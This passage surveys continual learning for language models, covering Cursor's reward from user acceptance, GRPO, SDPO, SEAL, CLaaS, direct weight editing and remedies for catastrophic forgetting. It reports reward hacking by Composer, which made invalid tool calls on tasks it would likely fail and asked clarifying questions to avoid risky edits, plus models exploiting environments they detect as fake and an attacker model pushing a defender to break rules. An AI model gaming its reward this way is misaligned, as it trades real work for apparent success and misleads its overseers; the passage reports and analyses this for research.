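The cheapest signal is whether the user accepts what the model offers. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of this data. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

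$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model trained on this reward learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, since a user can accept code with a bug in it. A model can also learn to earn the reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer did this twice. Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned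 to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also more likely to be caught, because people who need their work done will complain. This assumes that the reward captures what users want. With the clarifying questions it didn't, and Cursor's staff found the problem by monitoring a different metric. Reward hacking also occurs in simulated environments. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries to exploit it for a higher reward.

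### Verifiable outcomes and GRPO

A program can check the results of some work, for instance by running tests on code. Such a check doesn't depend on a user's mood, but a model can still exploit the check if it is poorly designed. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to satisfy a measure of complexity.

A popular algorithm for learning from these checks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

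$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug and only the first attempt passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives advantages of +0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Training makes every token of the first attempt more likely and every token of the others less likely. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

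GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the sum over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" restricts $\rho$ to the range between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in the successful attempt whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, so that $\rho$ is 1.3. The first term is 0.975 and the second is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. The minimum stays at 0.9 however much further the probability rises, so training has no reason to push it further.

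Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so one wrong character in a program penalizes all its tokens equally. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. More importantly for a deployed model, a real request usually comes only once. With one attempt in the group, the mean reward equals that attempt's reward, so the advantage is always zero.

### Textual feedback and SDPO

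Real work often produces more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. A failed program may return an error message with a line number, and a customer may explain what is wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) to learn from such text.

The model first answers a question $x$ with an attempt $y$ and receives feedback $f$. The system then puts the feedback in the model's context and recalculates the probability of every token in the same attempt. The model with the feedback acts as a teacher for the model without it, and training minimises the difference between their predictions:

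$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the attempt before token $t$, and the bar over $\theta$ means that training doesn't change the teacher. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their cartridges similarly, but with a document in the teacher's context instead of feedback.

Each possible token now has its own advantage, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a request for a function that returns the numbers up to $n$. The model wrote code that counted from 1 to $n$, and the feedback told it to leave out $n$. Suppose (these probabilities are invented) that the model gave the "+" in "n + 1" a probability of 0.9 without the feedback (the student) and 0.1 with it (the teacher). The "+" then has an advantage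 of log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, so training makes it less likely. A token such as "return", which is equally likely either way, has an advantage of 0, so training leaves it alone.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It can also learn when the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, by showing the teacher a successful attempt at the same question. In that setting, SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. But after five hours of training, GRPO led on biology with both models tested, for example by 59.9% to 56.8% with Qwen3-8B.

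SDPO can also be used for test-time training on a single problem. On programming problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. TTT-Discover can't handle these problems because they are pass-or-fail, and GRPO would have learned nothing on them until one attempt succeeded.

SDPO depends on the model understanding the feedback correctly. If a customer's correction is wrong, the model learns to imitate the answer that the correction misled it into giving. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) proposes sending correct attempts to GRPO, which follows the reward directly, and failed ones to SDPO.

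### Training data that the model writes

Some experience is plain text with no reward attached, such as a new manual. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite such text into better training material for itself. They call the method SEAL and each piece of rewritten material a self-edit.

SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit, and the system trains a LoRA adapter on that list. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The system tries five self-edits for each passage and trains the model on the one that led to the greatest improvement, so over time the model gets better at writing useful self-edits.

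The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, on questions about passages it could no longer see. The model trained on one passage at a time in the first column and on 200 passages together in the second.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
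| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw text did almost nothing, which suggests that fine-tuning a model on its logs isn't enough to teach it what they contain. Rewriting the text first helped a lot, and after two rounds of outer training the small model wrote slightly better training material for itself than GPT-4.1 did. But the researchers chose these passages because the model could already understand them when they were in its context, so its 47% score is probably well below what it would get by reading them.

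In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to alter the examples in ARC puzzles and how long to train on them. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it learned to make these choices. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

SEAL is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system fine-tunes a model and then questions it. One round of outer training covers 50 passages with five self-edits each, which would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage, which deployment seldom supplies. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions while the passage is still in its context. But a model that misread the passage would probably write both a false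 implication and a question that rewards it. Accuracy on earlier passages also declined as edits accumulated.

The name "self-adapting" overstates what SEAL does. The model supplies only training data and settings, and people wrote the procedure that uses them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that collects data or changes the scaffold.

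### CLaaS: learning from 100 scenarios

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service), tested lasting updates under conditions closer to deployment, where each situation occurs once. An agent uses CLaaS like any other hosted model, while the system trains on the agent's conversations in the background.

The researchers drew 100 scenarios at random from a public set and presented them in five groups of 20. In each scenario, the defender, Qwen3-8B, received instructions containing several rules, such as restrictions on format and content. A second model, the attacker, wrote messages meant to make it break a rule. The attacker had up to three tries and was told after each whether it had succeeded, so the attacks improved as the defender did. A program checked every answer. Without any training, the defender followed its rules in 54.3% of scenarios when the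 attacker had one try and in 27.2% when it had three.

CLaaS used two H100 chips, one to answer messages and one to train a rank-32 LoRA adapter. Training began once 32 examples were stored, and it ran alongside the conversations. A training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60 seconds, so the model could be updated several times during a single scenario. The server loaded the new adapter without stopping.

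GRPO was unsuitable because each scenario produced only one attempt. The researchers compared SDPO with PPO and REINFORCE++, which can both learn from single attempts. PPO measures each reward against a learned prediction, while REINFORCE++ measures it against the other rewards in the batch. The researchers also tested a version with fixed weights that added up to 20,000 tokens of past attacks and verdicts to the context. The table gives the averages over nine runs, in percent.

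| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Drop on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Context accumulation | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

SDPO finished with three times the success rate of context accumulation and forgot half as much. The first column, which Fallah and colleagues call forward transfer, matters most because a model could do well on earlier groups by remembering them. They don't subtract a baseline, but the model without learning scored 27.2%, which leaves a gain of about 34 points for SDPO and 1 point for context accumulation.

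SDPO learned so much from 100 scenarios largely because it reused each one many times. Each example stayed in a store for a set number of updates, and every update drew a random batch from it. SDPO reached 45.3% when examples stayed for one update, 68.4% for 25 and 75.2% for 50. REINFORCE++ improved from 31.2% to 43.9% with 25 updates but collapsed with 50, because by then the model had changed too much since it produced the examples. The clipped objective reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

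The comparison with context accumulation is less decisive than it looks from the numbers. The fixed-weight version received a raw record of attacks, without its own earlier answers or any lessons distilled from them, and it did slightly worse than the model that learned nothing. A good memory system might have done better. The task also favoured weight updates, because the defender had to acquire one general habit, obeying its instructions whatever the user wrote, and the feedback after each failure reminded it to do that. The result may not carry over to tasks that require remembering many specific facts, such as the names of 40 database tables.

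The researchers adjusted the settings for each method by hand, and too high a learning rate made the model collapse within one or two groups. An operator learning from live customers can't rerun the same month of requests to find a setting that works. They also measured forgetting only between groups of the same task, so the defender may have become worse at things nobody tested, such as helping users with harmless requests.

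### What companies report from production

Jain reports, from Cursor's own measurements, that the Tab model trained on users' responses made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. That helps programmers, but it is only weak evidence that the model writes better code.

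In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. A/B testing is a sound design, but the post doesn't give margins of error, the number of cycles behind the gains, or evidence of whether later cycles added as much as the first.

CLaaS trains a small adapter on one agent's conversations, while Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights using data from very many people and then gives everyone the new version. This lets copies of the model share what they learn. It also makes the phrase "without retraining" hard to apply, because training on billions of tokens several times a day is close to continuous training. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Start-ups such as Trajectory and Engram sell continual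 training, which is evidence of commercial interest but not of how well the method works.

### Models that edit weights directly

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his colleagues published a blog post on what they call weight-space programming, in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, changed other models' weights without gradient steps. Astra read the weight values, decided what was wrong and wrote new ones. It also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applies the idea to steering a real tractor, these networks played better than ones trained by PPO for 100 million steps.

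Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights that tended to get stuck in loops. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in 93% of cases the model reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing its answer. Astra examined the weights, tested its ideas on mathematics problems and settled on an edit to 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20 hours. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of unfinished answers fell by two-thirds. Most of the gain came from stopping the loops, so the edit seems to have let the model use an ability it already had. Astra achieved no significant gain with another small model, Gemma 3 270M.

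Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, Astra may be good at applying known repairs and much worse at fixing faults that nobody has described. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, and a full understanding of leading models is still a long way off.

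Follow-up work partly supports this caution. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a model that could read weights but not run code. Its readings looked more like simple arithmetic on nearby numbers, combined with prior expectations, than like tracing how a signal passes through the network. An edit that raises a score may therefore come from trial and error. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes that such readings of small image networks fail when the order of the labels is shuffled.

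Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write a program that calculates new weights from the old ones. They report in *WeightCode* that this adds new abilities while preserving existing ones. The same program also worked on separately trained networks, but copying the changed weights from one network to another did not.

These edits all started from a known fault or a described task, not from a model's experience in use. An operator could replace the training step with direct editing, starting from logged failures, but each edit would still need a reliable test. Astra spent 20 hours on one small model, which suggests that finding a good edit can take longer than a full cycle of Cursor's training.

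## Catastrophic forgetting and the methods against it

A lasting change to a model's weights, through training or a direct edit, can also change answers unrelated to the new material. Researchers call this interference, and catastrophic forgetting is its severe form. An example with only two weights can show how it happens.

### Interference in a model with two weights

Suppose a model has the weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$ and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for an input $(x_1, x_2)$. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, which the model already gets right. Task B has the input (0.6, 0.8) and the target 2. The model outputs 0.6, which is 1.4 too low.

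With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\text{answer} - \text{target})^2$ and a step size of 1, a gradient step adds the shortfall times the input to the weights:

$$(1, 0) + 1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.84, 1.12)$$

The model now answers B with exactly 2, but its answer to A has moved from 1 to 1.84. The damage is the product of the step size $\eta$, the shortfall on B and the overlap between the two inputs:

$$\eta \times e_B \times (x_A \cdot x_B) = 1 \times 1.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

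If the two inputs were at right angles (orthogonal), the overlap would be 0 and the step would leave A alone.

The model could have learned B without harming A. A's input has a 0 in the second position, so a step that changes only $w_2$ is orthogonal to that input and leaves A's answer unchanged. Raising $w_2$ to 1.75 makes B's answer 0.6 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 2, so the weights (1, 1.75) solve both tasks.

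Overlap can also help. A model that starts at (0, 0) and trains only on B ends at (1.2, 1.6), which improves its answer to A from 0 to 1.2. Forward transfer and interference come from the same overlap, so a method that removes all of it also prevents training on one task from improving performance on another.

Safe directions are much harder to find in a large model. Each task that the operator wants to protect rules out a direction. With two weights, protecting A leaves one direction free, and protecting both A and B leaves none. A language model has billions of weights, but it learned from trillions of tokens, and nobody has a list of everything it can do. To work out which directions would damage an ability, the operator also needs examples of that ability, and a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model seldom has its pre-training text. A language model's answer also isn't a simple weighted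 sum, so a direction that is safe at the current weights may be harmful a hundred steps later.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how much a real language model forgets. They taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next.

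The study compared two kinds of training data. In repeated-statement training, the model saw the same sentence repeatedly in two fixed formats. In varied-example training, it saw 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in a practical situation, and a contrast with the common belief that the fact contradicts.

The test questions were new to the model and didn't include the fact. Some asked for the fact itself, and others asked the model to use it, for example by deciding whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. Under lenient grading, the untrained model scored 4% without the fact in its prompt and 91% with it.

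After training on a single fact, the models could already recite more than they could use. With repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict scores, and varied examples reduced this gap to 3 or 4 points. Training eight times longer on the repeated sentence did not consistently help the model use the fact. With that longer training, using 24 rewordings and recall questions cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, although none of them showed the fact in use.

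The gap widened as the model learned more facts. After the twentieth fact, the model trained only on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 under strict grading, compared with 46% for the model trained only on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues then asked whether the early fact survives because of how the model learned it or how it learned the later ones. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of 24 facts, then trained every copy on the same ten later facts. The table gives the strict accuracy on the original fact after the ten later facts.

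| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training data for the original fact made no clear difference, while the data for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points. An operator therefore can't protect a fact by teaching it carefully once, because every later update has to be done carefully too.

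Part of the explanation may be the size of the updates. Training on one repeated sentence moves the weights further than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and in the two-weight model the damage to A grows with the length of the step. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for this, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from variety.

### Forgotten facts leave traces

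A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact has gone from the weights. O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, yet the median case kept 69% of the increase in log-probability from the original training. Of the model's wrong answers in these cases, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later. When asked about Zorvathine, for example, such a model may reply with something about the latest invented animal or law.

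Other work also suggests that forgotten facts may still be in the model. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment by Holmov and colleagues in which masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights undid more than 70% of the edits made by two well-known methods of changing facts in a model. If much forgetting is a loss of access, restoring a fact may take less computation than teaching it again. But a probability for one sentence is indirect evidence, and the 20-fact study didn't test whether anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

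Writing the facts into the model also harmed abilities unrelated to them. After 20 facts with varied examples, the better of the two kinds of data, the average score on 100 general items (school mathematics, academic knowledge and following formats) fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. This is a very large loss for 20 sentences. The model could still use fresh facts from its prompt, but its score on them fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. The 20 facts were an unusually hard case, because most of them contradicted what the model already knew.

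### Penalties on important weights

Researchers usually sort the remedies into three groups, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: regularisation, which limits changes to important weights; replay, which brings back old data; and added capacity. The best-known regularisation method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind introduced in 2017. While the model trains on task B, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

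$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, using the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to A's answers. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its value after task A, and the spring is stiffer for weights that A depends on more.

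In the two-weight example, A's answer depends only on $w_1$, so $F$ is (1, 0) and changes to $w_2$ add no penalty. Training then settles at (1, 1.75), where both terms of the loss are zero.

That works perfectly only because A's input lies along one of the weights. If the input were (0.8, 0.6), moving the weights in the direction (0.6, −0.8) would leave A's answer unchanged, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But $F$ would be (0.64, 0.36), and EWC would discourage the move anyway, because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. In a large network, where almost every ability depends on combinations of weights, EWC discourages many harmless changes.

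EWC also requires the operator to store an old value and an importance for every weight, which is 18 billion extra numbers for a model with 9 billion weights. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds that estimating Fisher information in models of this size takes a lot of computation, and that the estimates depend on implementation details. Recent papers mostly use EWC as a baseline.

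### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so the loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$, where $\mu$ weights the old data. In the example, training can alternate between the two tasks. After the step on B, a step on A brings $w_1$ back to 1 and leaves the weights at (1, 1.12). The answer to B is now 1.50, which reduces the shortfall from 1.4 to 0.50. Another step on each task reduces it to 0.18. Each round leaves 36% of the previous shortfall, so the weights approach (1, 1.75) without the need to calculate a safe direction.

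A large part of replay's appeal is that it needs no theory of which weights matter, but it does need the old data. An operator may have deleted customers' conversations for good reasons, and can't replay pre-training text it never had. One substitute is to have the model generate text from what it already knows and train on that along with the new material, although the model may not produce examples of an ability it rarely shows.

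Replay taken to its limit means training on everything together, and even that doesn't guarantee that the model learns. Wang and colleagues trained one adapter on 100 Wikipedia passages at once, along with written implications of each. The model then answered 26.5% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 28.2% without training. SEAL did much better on 200 passages with a very similar model, so the failure probably comes from the training recipe. Training can fail for reasons other than forgetting.

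### Low-rank and sparse updates

A LoRA adapter changes a model less than full fine-tuning usually does, which limits both what the model learns and what it forgets. But the 20-fact study used adapters and still found severe forgetting. An obvious next step is to keep each new adapter orthogonal to the earlier ones. O-LoRA, a method from 2023, adds a penalty on the overlap between the new adapter's input table $A_k$ and each earlier one $A_i$:

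$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\sum_{i<k}\lVert A_i A_k^{\top}\rVert^2$$

O'Neill and colleagues tested the penalty on their 20 facts with varied examples. As intended, it reduced the average overlap between adapters, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then correctly answered 46.7% of questions that required using earlier facts, compared with 44.4% without the penalty and 45.6% with ordinary merged adapters. These differences are too small to establish a benefit.

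The penalty had little overlap to remove, because the adapters were already nearly orthogonal by chance. Qwen3-4B represents each token with 2,560 numbers, and two random sets of 16 directions in a space that large overlap by about 16/2,560, or 0.006. Even with so little overlap, the model forgot more than half of what it should have known. The penalty also protects only the directions that earlier adapters used, which may not include all the directions that matter for answering questions about the facts those adapters learned.

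Sparse memory finetuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley proposed in 2025, restricts the update in a different way. Their model contains a memory layer, a very large table of slots, and reads only a few slots for each token. To learn a new text, the system updates only the slots that the model reads often for that text and rarely for ordinary text. In an invented example, the model might read 5,000 of a million slots for a passage about Zorvathine, but also read 4,500 of those for anything about metals or temperatures. The system would train only the other 500.

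Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts and then tested it on a standard set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after training a LoRA adapter and 11% after sparse memory finetuning, although it learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. Sparse memory finetuning requires a memory layer, which ordinary language models lack, so a developer would have to add one and train it first.

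### Self-distillation

Fine-tuning a model on somebody else's text pushes it towards that text in every respect, including style and word choice. Self-distillation is meant to change only the behaviour that the new information affects. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues published in 2026, works like SDPO, except that the teacher's context contains a demonstration of the task instead of feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues report less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning.

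The 20-fact study included a version of self-distillation in which the teacher had the new fact in its prompt, and the results only partly support the method. When the teacher wrote all the answers beforehand, the model ended with 13% strict accuracy on earlier facts. When the model wrote its own answers during training and the teacher supplied probabilities for their tokens, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on how the loss measured the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the model's. Plain fine-tuning on the varied examples gave 46%. Self-distillation may have done worse because the teacher for each fact was the current model with all its earlier updates, so the training targets reflected any damage those updates had done.

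*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) lists further risks of repeating self-distillation many times. Kim and colleagues found that training on a well-informed teacher can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty while it reasons. The model improved quickly on problems like those in training but lost up to 40% on unfamiliar ones. Other teams reported that the model collapsed when they repeated the process naively over a long training run.

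### Letting the model choose where to write

All of these methods follow a rule that people designed. In a method called SCoL, Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose for itself which of its layers to update for each text. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads a passage and lists up to ten of its 28 layers. The system attaches adapters to those layers, trains the adapters on implications of the passage, and merges them into the model.

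To teach the model to choose well, the system samples ten lists for each passage, tries all ten, and scores each with

$$r = \text{Acc}_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s<t}\big(b_s - \text{Acc}_s\big)$$

$\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy on questions about the current passage. $\text{Acc}_s$ is the current accuracy on an earlier passage, and $b_s$ is the accuracy on that passage just after the model learned it. If a list gives 40% accuracy on the new passage and lowers accuracy on the old ones by an average of 5 points, its reward with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.35. The system keeps the best update and moves to the next passage. After 50 passages, it returns to the starting weights and trains them to prefer the lists that scored higher. It does this twice.

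The table shows results on a stream of 100 new passages. The first column gives accuracy right after the model learned each passage, and the second gives accuracy on the earlier passages at the end of the stream.

| Method | Right after learning (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL-style updates, one passage after another | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
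| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

The forgetting term clearly helps, and SCoL retains far more than the SEAL-style updates. But at the end of the stream, the model answered fewer questions about the passages correctly than if it had never read them, scoring 7.7 points below a stateless baseline. The learned choice also retains hardly more than always updating the last ten layers, and its advantage is higher accuracy right after learning.

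Wang and colleagues found that the layers the model picked matched those with the highest Fisher information for the current passage 45.1% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice of ten layers. EWC protects weights with high Fisher information, but it measures that information on the old task, whereas a layer that is sensitive to the new passage is a natural place to store it.

SCoL also works without questions, by rewarding updates that make the current text more probable without making earlier texts less probable. Wang and colleagues split long documents into pieces of 2,048 tokens, had the model learn them one by one, and then asked a question without showing the document. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model answered correctly 42.3% of the time, against 38.0% with the whole document in its context. On documents of up to 64,000 tokens, it answered correctly 37.0%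 of the time, against 35.5% with the document in context and 41.5% for an adapter trained on the whole document at once. The set of longer documents has only 20 documents, so the 1.5-point lead over the model with the document in context is weak evidence.

The method is slow to train because it adapts and tests ten copies of the model for every passage, and it can't start later passages until it has finished the earlier ones. With more rounds of training, the model also tends to repeat the same few lists.

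### Google's sleep framework

In the two-weight example, the model could also learn task B by gaining a third weight that is active only for B. Setting it to 1.4 raises the answer to B from 0.6 to 2 and leaves $w_1$ and $w_2$ unchanged. Remedies that add capacity work this way, and Google's sleep framework is the most ambitious recent one. Behrouz and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in September 2025 and the current one in June 2026. Google Research (2026) presented the framework on its blog on 27 October.

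The framework builds on Nested Learning, in which blocks of weights update at different speeds. A fast block eventually overwrites what it holds, so the system has to copy the content to a slower block first. It does this in a phase without new input, which the researchers compare to deep sleep. Each block is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains several small sub-networks and a router that picks which to use for a given input. Before a fast block updates, the system takes four steps.

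1. It calculates the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a new low-rank expert to the next slower block.
3. It trains only that expert, so that the model with the fast block already updated behaves like the model before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears the experts that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block, which frees their capacity for new material.

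If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slower one every 10,000, the slower block receives ten transfers from the fast one before it passes its own content on. The old weights stay frozen, so training can't overwrite them.

For step 3, the teacher is the model before the update and the student is the enlarged model. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\,r(y) - \alpha\,D(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})\big]$$

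where $y$ is text that the student writes, $D$ is the difference between the two models' predictions, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The reward $r$ compares the student's continuation of a text with the teacher's. It combines a judgement of whether the two mean the same (1 or 0) with a measure of how closely the words match. If the two continuations have 20 tokens each and it takes 4 changes to turn one into the other, the second part is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, provided the system counts 4 changes as close enough. With equal weight on both parts and the same meaning, $r$ is 0.9. Behrouz and colleagues added this reward because the student had the knowledge after distillation alone but used it poorly.

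The second phase, called dreaming, modifies SEAL. The model writes synthetic training texts while each router also switches on one expert at random, which is meant to connect unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts with the highest gradient-based usefulness scores, plus a few random ones for variety. It then tests and rewards these texts as SEAL does.

On the SEAL test of questions about passages the model can no longer see, the results were as follows, in percent.

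| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming, which builds on SEAL's idea of self-written training data. Consolidation on its own adds about 4 points. On eight ARC puzzles with five attempts at each, sleep succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80%) and SEAL in 29 (72.5%), a difference of only three attempts.

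The experiments on forgetting test the framework's purpose more directly. The model first learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages absent from its training. When it learned both in sequence, performance dropped sharply with ordinary in-context learning, but with three consolidation stages it came close to the level it had reached on each language alone. In a second experiment, a model had to classify short texts while new categories kept arriving, and the sleep version beat EWC on all three datasets. However, two languages are a very short stream. The researchers also attribute forgetting to a lack of capacity, but they tested removing the extra experts only on mathematics competitions, where the score fell by about 1 point.

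Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, corrected claims that the method lets a model make itself smarter without supervision. In Google's post, the architecture is fixed and people wrote the training rules. The experiments used small open models, the new facts came from documents rather than users' conversations, and nobody outside the team had replicated the results. The publication also noted that a wrong fact is easy to correct before a sleep phase but hard to remove afterwards, because erasing one fact from a model's weights without harming others is an unsolved problem.

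Behrouz and colleagues give only relative figures for training time. A training step with their method takes about four times as long as one in ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long in total to reach the same scores in mathematics.

Added capacity creates a new difficulty in return. If the router mistakenly switches on the third weight for task A, the model answers 1 + 1.4 = 2.4. The old knowledge is intact, and the answer is wrong because the system has selected the wrong piece, much as an external memory can retrieve the wrong note. The slowest block also has no slower one to receive its content, and the developer reserves the room for new experts in advance, so it will eventually fill up. (A different paper with the same main title, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, in *Language Models Need Sleep*, takes another route. Its model goes over its accumulated context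 several times, stores the result in fast-changing weights and then empties its KV cache.)

### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains on a long series of tasks can also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This is separate from forgetting, since a network could remember everything and still be unable to learn more.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta published the clearest demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They trained an image network on 2,000 tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. The network reached up to 89% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, its accuracy had fallen to 77%, about the same as a model with no hidden layers, although the tasks had not become harder.

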